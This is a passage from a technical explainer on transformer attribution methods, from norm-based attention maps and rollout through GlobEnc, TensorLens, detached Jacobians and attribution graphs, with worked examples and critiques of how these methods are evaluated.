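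$$c_{t,s} = \sum_j A^{j}_{t,s}\, W_O^{j} W_V^{j}\, x_s + [s=t]\, x_s ,$$

where $j$ runs over the heads and the last term counts only when the source is the position itself. These vectors add up to the input of the LayerNorm, $y_t = \sum_s c_{t,s}$. Its output is then

$$\text{LayerNorm}(y_t) = \beta + \sum_s \gamma \odot \frac{c_{t,s}-\mu(c_{t,s})}{\sigma(y_t)} ,$$

and the length of each term in the sum is the new score. As in direct logit attribution, $\sigma$ keeps the value it had in this run, so the terms add up exactly to the output.

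To summarise a map in one number, the researchers defined the context-mixing ratio. They take the length of everything that came from other positions and divide it by the sum of that length and the length of what the position kept from itself. These are the averages for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type:

| What the map includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
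| attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| weights, with a fixed half for the residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| weights, value vectors and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| all of these and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judging by the raw attention weights, nearly all of a position's new vector comes from other tokens, but in the widest map less than a fifth does. Most of the drop comes from including the residual, which is a much longer vector than the attention output added to it. LayerNorm lowers this share a little more because its learned scales $\gamma$ shrink the attention output more than the residual.

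The group tested 32 models, including BERT in five sizes and 25 separately trained copies of BERT-base. The widest map consistently gave the lowest ratio, but smaller models mixed more, with a ratio of 37% in BERT-tiny compared with 15% in BERT-large. In BERT-base, the ratio was also higher for the tokens that stand in for hidden words, at 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers, as expected, since the model can only fill in those words from their context.

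Kobayashi and colleagues thought this might explain why other researchers had been able to remove many heads, or replace their attention patterns with uniform ones, without losing much accuracy. If attention adds a short vector to a long one, disturbing the attention should change little. But a short vector can still have a large effect if later layers depend on its direction. Backup heads could also explain why removing heads does little damage.

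### MLPs

An MLP works on each position separately, but it still belongs in a map between tokens because the vector it receives already contains information from several tokens. The MLP can enlarge one token's part of that vector and shrink another's. This effect is hard to measure because the activation function $g$ of a sum isn't the sum of the separate values of $g$.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients, a method that multiplies each input by the function's average slope between a baseline and the actual input. Their baseline is zero. If a neuron's total input is $p$ and source $s$ supplied $p_s$ of it, the average slope is $g(p)/p$, and the calculation reduces to

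$$\text{share of } s = p_s\,\frac{g(p)}{p} .$$

Each token's share of the neuron's output equals its share of the input. Multiplying these output shares by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives one vector per token, and the residual and normalisation steps then work as before.

This division is exact, but it can hide a token's influence. Suppose one token adds 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another adds −4. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs zero and both tokens get a share of zero. Yet without the second token, the neuron would have output 3.

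The researchers studied eleven BERT and RoBERTa models, as well as GPT-2 and OPT, two small models that predict the next word. They compared the maps before and after each step and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two. On average, an MLP changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and by 0.15 in GPT-2. The MLPs often strengthened links between pieces of the same word or between words in a fixed phrase. How often words occur together explained little of this, since its correlation with the changes in BERT-base was only 0.06 to 0.14.

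The residual connection and normalisation that followed cancelled much of this change. In most layers, the residual that bypasses the MLP was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. The normalisation offset the change further because $\gamma$ tended to be small in the few dimensions where the MLP outputs had very large values. When the researchers ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest $\gamma$, the MLP's average effect on the map fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

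They take this as a sign that some of the processing is redundant. This is less convincing for GPT-2, a pre-norm model, because the normalisation they measured there affects only the next attention layer's input. Later components, which have their own $\gamma$, can still use what the MLP added.

### Attention rollout

Each of these maps covers a single layer, but in later layers the vector at each position is already a mixture of several tokens. Even a little mixing per layer adds up. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers took 18.8% of each vector from other positions, only about 8% of the final vector would have stayed at its own position throughout.

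Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. They average the attention weights over the heads in each layer to get a matrix $\bar A^{\ell}$, add the identity matrix to represent the residual, and halve the result so that each row still sums to one. They then multiply the layers together:

$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\cdots \hat A^{2}\hat A^{1} .$$

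Take a model with two tokens and two layers, in which the first token can attend only to itself. In layer 1, the second position gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to itself. In layer 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the residual gives

$$\hat A^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{2}\hat A^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.37 & 0.63\end{pmatrix}.$$

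The bottom row shows where the final vector at the second position came from. The first token's share is 0.37, although the raw weight in layer 2 was only 0.2. This share is the sum of 0.1 that moved across in layer 2 and $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ that moved across in layer 1 and stayed there.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in models where tokens can't attend to later ones. In the example, credit can move from the second token to the first but not back, so ten more layers like layer 2 would reduce the second token's share from 0.63 to 0.22. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

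Their other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from a position back to each input token. It is much slower than rollout because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens rather than the square.

They tested both on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To estimate each token's importance, they replaced the token with an unknown-word marker and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. For the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on film reviews. Its correlations with input gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 in the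 first model.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the evaluation of rollout used no benchmark with relevance labels independent of the model, and compared rollout with no attribution method except raw attention. The missing comparison is a weakness, but independent labels record which words should matter, and these may not be the words the model used.

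### GlobEnc

Rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual also conflicts with the measured mixing ratios, which are far below 50%. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced rollout's attention weights with norm-based maps in *GlobEnc*. Their map of a BERT layer includes the value vectors, both residual connections and both LayerNorms. It leaves out the MLP's own output because they couldn't divide it among tokens with a linear formula, but the MLP still affects the divisor of the second LayerNorm. They then multiplied the maps across layers, as in rollout.

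They fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and compared each token's score with its saliency, the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the token's embedding, entry by entry, by the gradient of the correct class's score. The table gives the average rank correlation with saliency after multiplying across layers:

| What each layer's map includes | Film reviews | Sentence inference | Hate speech |
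|---|---|---|---|
| attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| weights and a fixed half for the residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| weights and a measured share for the residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| norms with value vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| norms and a fixed half for the residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| norms and the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| the same and the first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
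| the same and both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Including the value vectors and the actual residual greatly improves the map. But adding the first LayerNorm without the second makes it worse than useless, even though that LayerNorm is calculated exactly. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two LayerNorms have extreme scales that work in opposite directions, so they probably partly cancel each other out. A map with only one of them includes a distortion that the model later corrects. Adding a component can therefore make a map less accurate if the map omits a neighbouring component that offsets it.

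Multiplying the maps across layers also mattered. On the film reviews, the product had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the last layer's map alone. The maps are also quick to compute. All the versions for 256 reviews took five seconds, while a gradient-based map of the links between positions in every layer took about two hours.

Still, a high correlation with saliency shows only that the two methods agree. Saliency is itself a length and has no sign, so this test can't show whether a map handles cancellation correctly.

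### What the maps lose: signs and dimensions

A norm is never negative, so when one layer undoes what another did, the map shows two contributions instead of none. For example, suppose two tokens both start at 1 in a residual stream with a single coordinate and no normalisation. In layer 1, a head adds 0.5 times the first token's value to the second position, which becomes 1.5. In layer 2, another head adds −0.5 times the first token's value, and the second position returns to 1. The first token's net contribution is zero because layer 2 erased what layer 1 added, much as the MLP in the earlier worked example erased part of the head's contribution.

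The norm-based maps give a different result. In layer 1, the contributions to the second position have lengths 0.5 and 1, so the first token's share is 1/3. In layer 2, the lengths are 0.5 and 1.5, and its share is 1/4. Multiplying the maps gives the first token

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac12 ,$$

or half the credit for a vector that it didn't change. Rollout with raw attention weights has the same limitation, since those weights are never negative either. In any product of non-negative matrices, each path from one token to another can only add to the total.

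Cancellation within a layer causes a similar problem. If two tokens add opposite vectors to the same position, both get high scores although their sum is zero. Computing the map for a particular output doesn't necessarily preserve the signs of the contributions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* uses gradients to produce a separate map for each class, but its method removes negative contributions at intermediate steps.

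The maps also don't record which dimensions carried the information. Suppose the vector at position 2 is $(1,1)$, where the first coordinate came from token 1 and the second from token 2. A head in the next layer copies only the second coordinate to position 3. Nothing from token 1 reaches position 3, but the first map assigns half of position 2 to token 1, so multiplying the maps assigns part of position 3 to token 1 as well.

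Rollout multiplies the attention patterns of two heads in a row, as in a virtual attention head, but leaves out the product of their $W_{OV}$ matrices. That product can be zero if the later head doesn't read what the earlier one wrote. Norm-based maps use each layer's matrices to compute vector lengths, but they also discard the vectors' directions before multiplying across layers. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single matrix between positions can't represent both attention and MLPs, because attention mixes positions and MLPs mix dimensions.

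### Which maps remain in use in 2026

Atad and colleagues compare the newer TensorLens with four of these maps: averaged attention weights, the 2020 and 2021 norm-based maps, and GlobEnc's map. They combine each map across layers both by multiplying and by averaging, which gives eight baselines. They cite the 2023 map with MLPs but don't test it, so their experiments don't show how much of TensorLens's advantage on most encoder and image models comes from including the MLPs. They couldn't apply GlobEnc to Pythia-1B or Phi-1.5, which run attention and the MLP in parallel.

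Their results raise doubt about whether the maps should be multiplied at all. They masked tokens in order of their scores and measured how far the model's final hidden vector moved, where a larger movement means a better ranking. On Pythia-1B, the multiplied maps scored between 0.21 and 0.31, while the averaged maps scored between 3.48 and 3.71. Averaging also scored higher in the other four language models for which they report both methods. Rollout's bias towards early tokens may explain part of the gap in models that predict the next word, but it can't explain the smaller gap in ModernBERT, which attends in both directions.

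Rollout is also still used on image models, where the tokens are patches of a picture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses the original form, including the fixed weight of one half for the residual, because it stays close to the attention matrices the model computes. The paper also notes that rollout gives the same map whichever class the model predicts.

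## TensorLens and the whole model as one linear map for one input

The widened attention maps lose signs and dimensions because they reduce each pair of positions to a single number before multiplying the layers together. TensorLens (Atad et al., January 2026) leaves that reduction until the end. It keeps a $d \times d$ matrix for each pair of positions, so the multiplication preserves the sign and direction of everything that passes between them.

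This works because each part of a transformer multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. For instance, attention multiplies the value vectors by the attention pattern. If we fix all these multipliers at their values from one run, the whole model becomes a linear map for that input.

### Building the map

Suppose the prompt has $n$ tokens, and let $X$ be the table with one row of $d$ numbers per position. Stacking its columns gives one long vector, $\text{vec}(X)$, with $nd$ entries. The derivation also needs the Kronecker product $B \otimes A$, which replaces each entry $b_{ik}$ of $B$ with the block $b_{ik}A$. The two fit together through the rule

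$$\text{vec}(A\,X\,B^{\top}) = (B \otimes A)\,\text{vec}(X).$$

An attention head already has this form. Its pattern $A$ mixes the rows of $X$, which are positions, and its matrix $W_O W_V$ mixes the columns, which are dimensions. Adding up the heads $j$ gives the matrix for the whole attention layer:

$$\mathcal A = \sum_j W_O^{j}W_V^{j} \otimes A^{j}.$$

Each entry of $\mathcal A$ links one coordinate at one position to one coordinate at another. If a head's attention weight on position $s$ is 0.6, and the entry of $W_O W_V$ from coordinate $k$ to coordinate $i$ is 0.5, then the head contributes $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ to the entry of $\mathcal A$ that links coordinate $k$ at position $s$ to coordinate $i$ at the attending position.

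In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear already, so only the divisors need fixing:

$$\mathcal N = \Big[\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\big)\Big] \otimes \operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_1},\dots,\frac{1}{\sigma_n}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\sigma_t$ is the divisor at position $t$ in this run.

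The MLP's activation function isn't linear, but its output is always some multiple of its input. If a neuron's input is $z$, then $g(z) = \frac{g(z)}{z}\, z$, and TensorLens fixes the ratio:

$$\mathcal M = (W_{\text{out}} \otimes I)\;\Psi\;(W_{\text{in}} \otimes I), \qquad \Psi = \operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{g(z)}{z}\Big).$$

The 2023 attention maps with MLPs divided a neuron's output in the same way, so in both methods a neuron that outputs zero passes on no credit.

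A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so it turns $\mathcal A$ into $I + \mathcal A$. One pre-norm block and the whole model are then

$$\mathcal T^{\ell} = \big(I+\mathcal M^{\ell}\mathcal N_2^{\ell}\big)\big(I+\mathcal A^{\ell}\mathcal N_1^{\ell}\big), \qquad \mathcal T = \mathcal N_{\text{final}}\,\mathcal T^{L}\cdots\mathcal T^{2}\,\mathcal T^{1}.$$

In a post-norm model such as BERT, each normalisation goes outside the bracket instead. Biases add a constant vector that belongs to no particular token. Writing $y_t$ for the final normalised vector at position $t$, we get

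$$y_t = \sum_s \mathcal T_{t,s}\, h_s^0 + b_t ,$$

where $\mathcal T_{t,s}$ is the $d \times d$ block that links input position $s$ to output position $t$, and $b_t$ collects the biases. The word "tensor" refers to the four indices of this array, two for positions and two for dimensions.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path through the layers, and terms with opposite signs cancel. In the earlier example where layer 2 erased what layer 1 had added, the two terms are 0.5 and −0.5, so the first token correctly gets no credit, whereas the norm-based maps gave it half the credit.

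### Reducing the map to scores

A table of $d \times d$ blocks is hard to read, so Atad and colleagues propose three ways of turning each block into one number:

- "Norm" takes the norm of the block, $\|\mathcal T_{t,s}\|$.
- "In+Out" computes $y_t \cdot \mathcal T_{t,s} h_s^0$. Without biases, these scores add up to the squared length of $y_t$.
- The class-specific version computes $u_w \cdot \mathcal T_{t,s} h_s^0$, where $u_w$ is token $w$'s row in $W_U$. These scores add up to the logit of $w$, again without biases.

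The three can disagree even in the example with one head, one MLP and a final normalisation. Suppose the head copied its $(2,0)$ from an earlier token whose embedding is $(2,0)$, by attending only to that token and using $W_O W_V = I$. The ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its ratio is 1 and the frozen MLP multiplies the first coordinate by −0.5. Adding the residual leaves a factor of 0.5. The final divisor is 1, so both tokens have the same block:

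$$\mathcal T_{\text{source}} = \mathcal T_{\text{current}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The source token's class-specific score is $(1,0)\cdot(1,0) = 1$, and the current token, whose embedding is $(0,1)$, scores 0. Direct logit attribution gave the head +2 and the MLP −1. TensorLens combines these into a net score of 1 for the source token.

In+Out gives both tokens a score of 1 because it also counts the second coordinate, which came from the current token but doesn't affect this logit. Norm also gives them equal scores, because their blocks are identical. Norm ignores the embeddings, so it measures how strongly the map could transmit a vector from that position.

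### The Jacobian of the frozen model

Atad and colleagues compute the matrix without carrying out the Kronecker products. They run the model once and save its attention patterns, activation ratios and normalisation divisors. They then hold these values constant, which makes the model linear, and differentiate it. The Jacobian of a linear function is the function's own matrix, so this gives the matrix for the whole model.

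Golden (2025) had used the same trick eight months earlier in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. He called the result the "detached Jacobian", after the command that makes PyTorch treat a quantity as a constant when computing derivatives. It consists of one $d \times d$ matrix per input token, which together give the output vector at the last position.

Golden took the idea from image-denoising networks that use ReLU and have no biases. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, and for any function that scales this way, the ordinary Jacobian times the input gives the output exactly. Transformers don't scale this way, because a normalised vector has the same length however long the input was, so Golden has to freeze the divisors, the attention patterns and the activation gates before taking the Jacobian.

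Golden tested this on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, including a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama. The matrices reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ using 32-bit numbers and about $10^{-3}$ using 16-bit numbers. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used 64-bit numbers and reduced the error to below $10^{-13}$. Since the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it must be rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output.

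The worked example shows the same failure. Multiplying each embedding by the true derivative of the logit gives 0.5 for the source token and −0.5 for the current token. These add up to 0, but the logit is 1.

An exact match confirms that the algebra is right, but it doesn't test how the map divides credit among the tokens, because many other sets of matrices give the same output for the same input. For example, one matrix could turn the last token's embedding straight into the output vector, with the matrices for all the other tokens set to zero. The error would be equally small, but the map would give the last token all the credit. The detached Jacobian follows the model's own operations, which is a better argument for it than its small reconstruction error.

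Golden split each matrix into singular vectors, which are pairs of input and output directions ranked by how strongly the matrix links them. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix. When Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" as the next word, the leading output directions decoded to candidates such as "most" and "first", and many of the input directions decoded to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". In the early layers, the decoded words were unintelligible. These results are suggestive, but they call for the same caution, because a singular vector describes how the frozen map would treat an input the model never received, and the real model would have computed a different map for that input.

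Golden tried applying a map to new inputs. He computed one from an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied the embeddings of another prompt by it, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". Gemma 3 12B described a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge" instead of a memorial and museum in New York. Something in the map clearly carries over to other prompts, but a few pilot examples can't show how reliably.

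### Matching the output and matching the slope

If the input changes, the real model computes new patterns, ratios and divisors, so the frozen map can mispredict the new output.

In the worked example, suppose we multiply the source token's embedding by a factor $c$. The head then adds $(2c,0)$, the MLP subtracts half of that, and the logit is

$$z(c) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{(c^2+1)/2}} .$$

The frozen map keeps the divisor at 1 and predicts a logit of $c$, so its slope is 1. The true slope at $c=1$ is 0.5, because a longer vector also has a larger divisor. The table compares both predictions with the real logit:

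| $c$ | Real logit | Frozen map | Straight line with the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.00496 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| 1.1 | 1.046 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.265 | 2 | 1.5 |

The true slope predicts the effect of small changes much better than the frozen map does. The frozen map is exact when we remove the source token, but only because nothing else feeds the first coordinate, so the divisor doesn't matter. If we remove the current token's embedding instead, the divisor shrinks and the logit rises to 1.414. The frozen map assigns that token a contribution of 0, so it would predict no change.

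Activation functions add a second discrepancy. SiLU, which many recent models use in their MLPs, is $g(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=1$ the frozen ratio $g(z)/z$ is 0.731, but the derivative is 0.928. The two can even have opposite signs. At $z=-2$ the ratio is 0.119 and the derivative is −0.091, so slightly increasing the input lowers the neuron's output, although under the frozen map the output would rise. For ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are equal everywhere except at zero. The Jacobian lens uses true derivatives, averaged over many texts.

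### The error bound

Atad and colleagues call TensorLens a direct local approximation of the model and support this with a bound. If $F$ is the model, $\mathcal T_X$ is the frozen map for input $X$ (including its biases) and $\epsilon$ is a change to the input, then

$$\big\|\mathcal T_X(X+\epsilon)-F(X+\epsilon)\big\| \;\le\; \|\mathcal T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \big\|F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\big\| .$$

The proof uses the fact that the map and the model agree at $X$. The error is therefore the difference between the predicted change and the actual change, and the length of that difference is at most the sum of the lengths of the two changes.

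The bound is true, but it allows the error to be larger than the change that the map is supposed to predict. A predictor that always returns the original output, whatever the new input is, has an error exactly equal to the second term on the right. It therefore satisfies a tighter bound than TensorLens does, even though it never predicts any change.

The usual standard for a local approximation is Taylor's theorem. If $J$ is the true Jacobian and $K$ limits the size of the second derivatives near $X$, then

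$$\big\|F(X)+J\epsilon-F(X+\epsilon)\big\| \;\le\; \tfrac{K}{2}\,\|\epsilon\|^2 .$$

Making the change ten times smaller makes this bound a hundred times smaller, whereas the terms in the TensorLens bound shrink only about tenfold. The errors in the table follow the same pattern. Going from $c=1.1$ to $c=1.01$ reduces the frozen map's error from 0.054 to 0.005, and the tangent's from 0.0036 to 0.00004.

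Atad and colleagues also give an upper bound on $\|\mathcal T_X\|$ that is a product of one factor per layer. Each factor contains the norms of that layer's weights and the square root of the number of tokens, so the bound can become very large in a deep model. Golden warns that his own map would be extremely different for an input even a short distance away, but adds that this may matter less for language models, since real inputs only use the embeddings of actual tokens.

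### Products between tokens

When a model multiplies two quantities, the choice of which one to freeze also affects which token gets the credit. Suppose token 1 supplies the number 2, token 2 supplies the number 3, and the model multiplies them to get 6. If we freeze token 1's value, the product is linear in token 2's value, so token 2 gets all the credit, and freezing token 2's value instead gives all the credit to token 1. We could also split the credit equally, giving each token 3. All three attributions add up to 6, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

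Gated MLPs contain exactly this kind of product. In Llama 3, each MLP layer computes

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{SiLU}(Wx)\odot(Zx),$$

where $W$ and $Z$ are two learned matrices. Golden freezes the whole SiLU factor and lets credit pass through $Zx$ only. A token that opened the gate gets nothing for it. Freezing $Zx$ and the ratio inside SiLU would have sent the credit through $Wx$ instead, with the same output and the same tiny reconstruction error. Atad and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about their own ratio $g(z)/z$, which they chose because it is simple and didn't derive from any notion of a best approximation.

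### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Attention multiplies a pattern by value vectors, and both TensorLens and the detached Jacobian freeze the pattern. They therefore assign credit to the token whose information the head copied, but none to the tokens that determined which token the head attended to.

Suppose a prompt lists two colours, red and blue, and its last word determines which one a head attends to and copies. The frozen map attributes the answer entirely to the copied colour. It attributes none of the answer to the last word, even though changing that word changes the answer.

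The induction head is a realistic case. The frozen map attributes the copying to the earlier "ley" and doesn't show the match between the two "Durs" tokens that made the copying possible.

The true derivative includes a term that the frozen map leaves out. If $e_s$ is a head's score for position $s$ before the softmax, $v_s$ is the vector it would copy from there (after $W_O$), and $a = \sum_r A_r v_r$ is its output, then

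$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial e_s} = A_s\,(v_s - a).$$

Switching to the ordinary Jacobian doesn't always solve the problem. In a saturated head, such as the induction head, this term almost vanishes because $a$ nearly equals $v_s$ at the chosen position and $A_s$ is nearly zero everywhere else.

### Attribution graphs

The method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) is much more detailed but has the same omission. It replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are separately trained networks whose features are only occasionally active. For any one input, the transcoders and the value paths of the attention heads form an exactly linear graph, and the method needs only one forward and one backward pass to trace influence through it.

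Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs take a similar approach. Each node is a feature, such as "this is the name of an aunt", and each edge is the linear influence of one feature on a later one. The graphs therefore break a prediction down further than TensorLens, which shows only how much came from each token. But they also freeze the attention patterns, so like TensorLens they don't explain how the model computed those patterns.

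In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) admit that the gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. They give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". That edge shows where the name came from, but not why the model attended to it.

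Their solution is to split up the attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score is a product of the vectors at the two positions. If the vector at the current position is a sum of features $f_i$, and the one at the earlier position a sum of features $g_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$e_{t,s} \propto \sum_i\sum_j f_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, g_j .$$

For "Aunt Sally", the largest pairs showed that the heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then reduced the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", changing only what these heads used to compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

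They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads at once. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that later heads start attending to the name when the earlier ones stop, which would be self-repair in the attention patterns.

In another test, Haiku answered yes or no to whether a banana is yellow and, in a second version, whether it is red. The graphs for both versions showed that "banana" strongly influenced the answer. The difference lay in which attention heads carried that influence, not in the features on that word. One set of heads carried it when the colour matched the fruit, and another set when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to the heads' queries was enough to change the answer from yes to no. A method that credits only the copied token would give "banana" a high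 score both times and miss the comparison that determined the answer.

The pairwise scores explain each attention score separately, but the softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores, so a head may attend to one token mainly because another token's score was low. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative contributions but have no automatic way to find the important ones. In models that rotate the queries and keys according to position, part of the score depends on the distance between tokens and can't be assigned to any feature.

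Tracking which heads carry each edge is difficult when two features are many layers apart, because the number of paths through different heads grows exponentially with depth. The researchers avoided this by identifying features after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, this gives up the linear influence through the MLPs that transcoders had made possible.

Work on this problem continued in 2026. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at ICML that year, splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few readable parts, including some for categories of meaning and some that bind items together. Neuronpedia, an interactive interpretability website, now offers graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention. Selecting one of these nodes shows the pairs of features that contributed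 most to where it attended. TensorLens has no comparable extension, and its scores don't show which features contributed to where the model attended.

### Masking tests

Atad and colleagues used the same masking test on TensorLens and the eight baselines built from older attention maps. They masked up to 30% of the input and used the area under the curve to summarise how much the final hidden vector moved.

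TensorLens did best on models that classify their input. On DeiT-base, an image model, the area was more than 0.82 for In+Out and 0.66 for Norm, compared with less than 0.6 for every baseline. On BERT with film reviews, the figures were 0.158 and 0.101, compared with less than 0.09 for the baselines. The methods ranked in the same order on RoBERTa and a smaller DeiT.

The results are different for models that predict the next token. The table compares the best TensorLens score with the best score from an averaged map. For next-token models, a second measure is the change in the probability of the original prediction.

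| Model and task | Hidden vector: TensorLens | Hidden vector: averaged map | Probability: TensorLens | Probability: averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, next token | 3.708 | 3.708 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| Pico-570M, next token | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Phi-1.5, next token | 0.892 | 0.934 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| ModernBERT, film reviews | 0.112 | 0.077 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 270M, film reviews | 0.049 | 0.024 | – | – |

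On the three next-token models, an averaged attention map that includes value vectors, residuals and some normalisation does as well as TensorLens or slightly better, with far less computation. On Phi-1.5, two averaged maps move the hidden vector further than any version of TensorLens does, although Atad and colleagues describe TensorLens as always first or second.

The researchers suggest that next-token models depend mostly on nearby tokens, so the test doesn't separate good rankings from mediocre ones. Gemma 3 offers some support. It has the same one-directional attention as the next-token models, but they had trained it to judge film reviews, and TensorLens was clearly ahead in that test. The comparison is only suggestive because the model and the texts both differ from those in the other tests.

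Masking is also a large change, and the frozen map was computed for the unmasked input. If masking a token redirects a head's attention, the hidden vector may change a lot even if the token had no credit in the map. A good result therefore shows that the scores are useful for ranking tokens, but not that each score equals the effect of removing its token. The tests also used the maps without their bias terms, so in models with biases the scores didn't quite add up to the output.

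### Decoding relations

The other experiment tests whether a frozen map works on inputs other than the one it was computed for. It builds on a 2024 method by Hernandez and colleagues, who found that a single linear map can sometimes represent a relation, such as the one between an occupation and a workplace. Given "A teacher typically works at a", the model predicts "school". A map computed from a few such examples might turn the vector for "doctor" into "hospital" without running the model.

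Hernandez and colleagues built the map from the true Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the subject, "teacher". Atad and colleagues instead averaged the frozen maps of three examples, including their biases, and applied the average to new subjects. They tested this on Pythia-1B by counting how often the averaged map's top answer matched the model's, and averaged the results over six random splits of the examples.

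The frozen maps were more accurate on most of the relations, which covered facts, common sense and social biases. On some, such as the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods' accuracy was close to chance.

This is better evidence of generalisation than the reconstruction error, because the map was tested on inputs it wasn't computed from. But Hernandez and colleagues designed the older method for hidden states in the middle of the model, after the early layers have processed the subject. Atad and colleagues applied it to the input embeddings, to match their own starting point. This makes the comparison a fair test of the two kinds of map over the whole model, but it doesn't show whether TensorLens would beat the older method as people normally use it.

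The selection of examples also made the task easier. All the prompts for a relation needed the same number of tokens, since the map has a separate block for each position. Because Pythia-1B is small, the test included only cases where the right answer was among the model's top 20 predictions.

### Memory and computing time

The full map has $(nd)^2$ entries. For a prompt of 128 tokens in a model of width 2,048, that is about $6.9 \times 10^{10}$, or 275 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Atad and colleagues therefore compute only the part for one output position, usually the last. That part has $n d^2$ entries, about $5.4 \times 10^{8}$, and takes just over 2 gigabytes. Running the frozen model once per input coordinate would still give the full map, but this prompt would need 262,144 runs, which the software can process in batches.

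Some scores don't need even the smaller array. The class-specific score of a token is its embedding multiplied by the gradient of one logit in the frozen model, and a single backward pass gives that gradient for every token. In+Out works the same way if we hold $y_t$ constant. Only the Norm version and applications that use the blocks themselves, such as relation decoding, need all the entries for the output position.

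Atad and colleagues say their experiments were limited to models of up to about a billion parameters. Golden used larger models but short prompts. Computing the full set of matrices for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B took about ten seconds on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. For longer prompts, he computed only the leading singular vectors. He could compute 16 per token for up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B, and one per token for more than 400 tokens on a GPU with 80 gigabytes.

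## The logit lens

Unlike TensorLens, the logit lens produces a score for each token in the vocabulary. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate residual vector, as if every later layer added nothing. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT had used essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

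### Decoding an unfinished vector

The model's logits depend on the vector after layer $\ell$ and on everything the later layers add to it. The logit lens drops the later additions:

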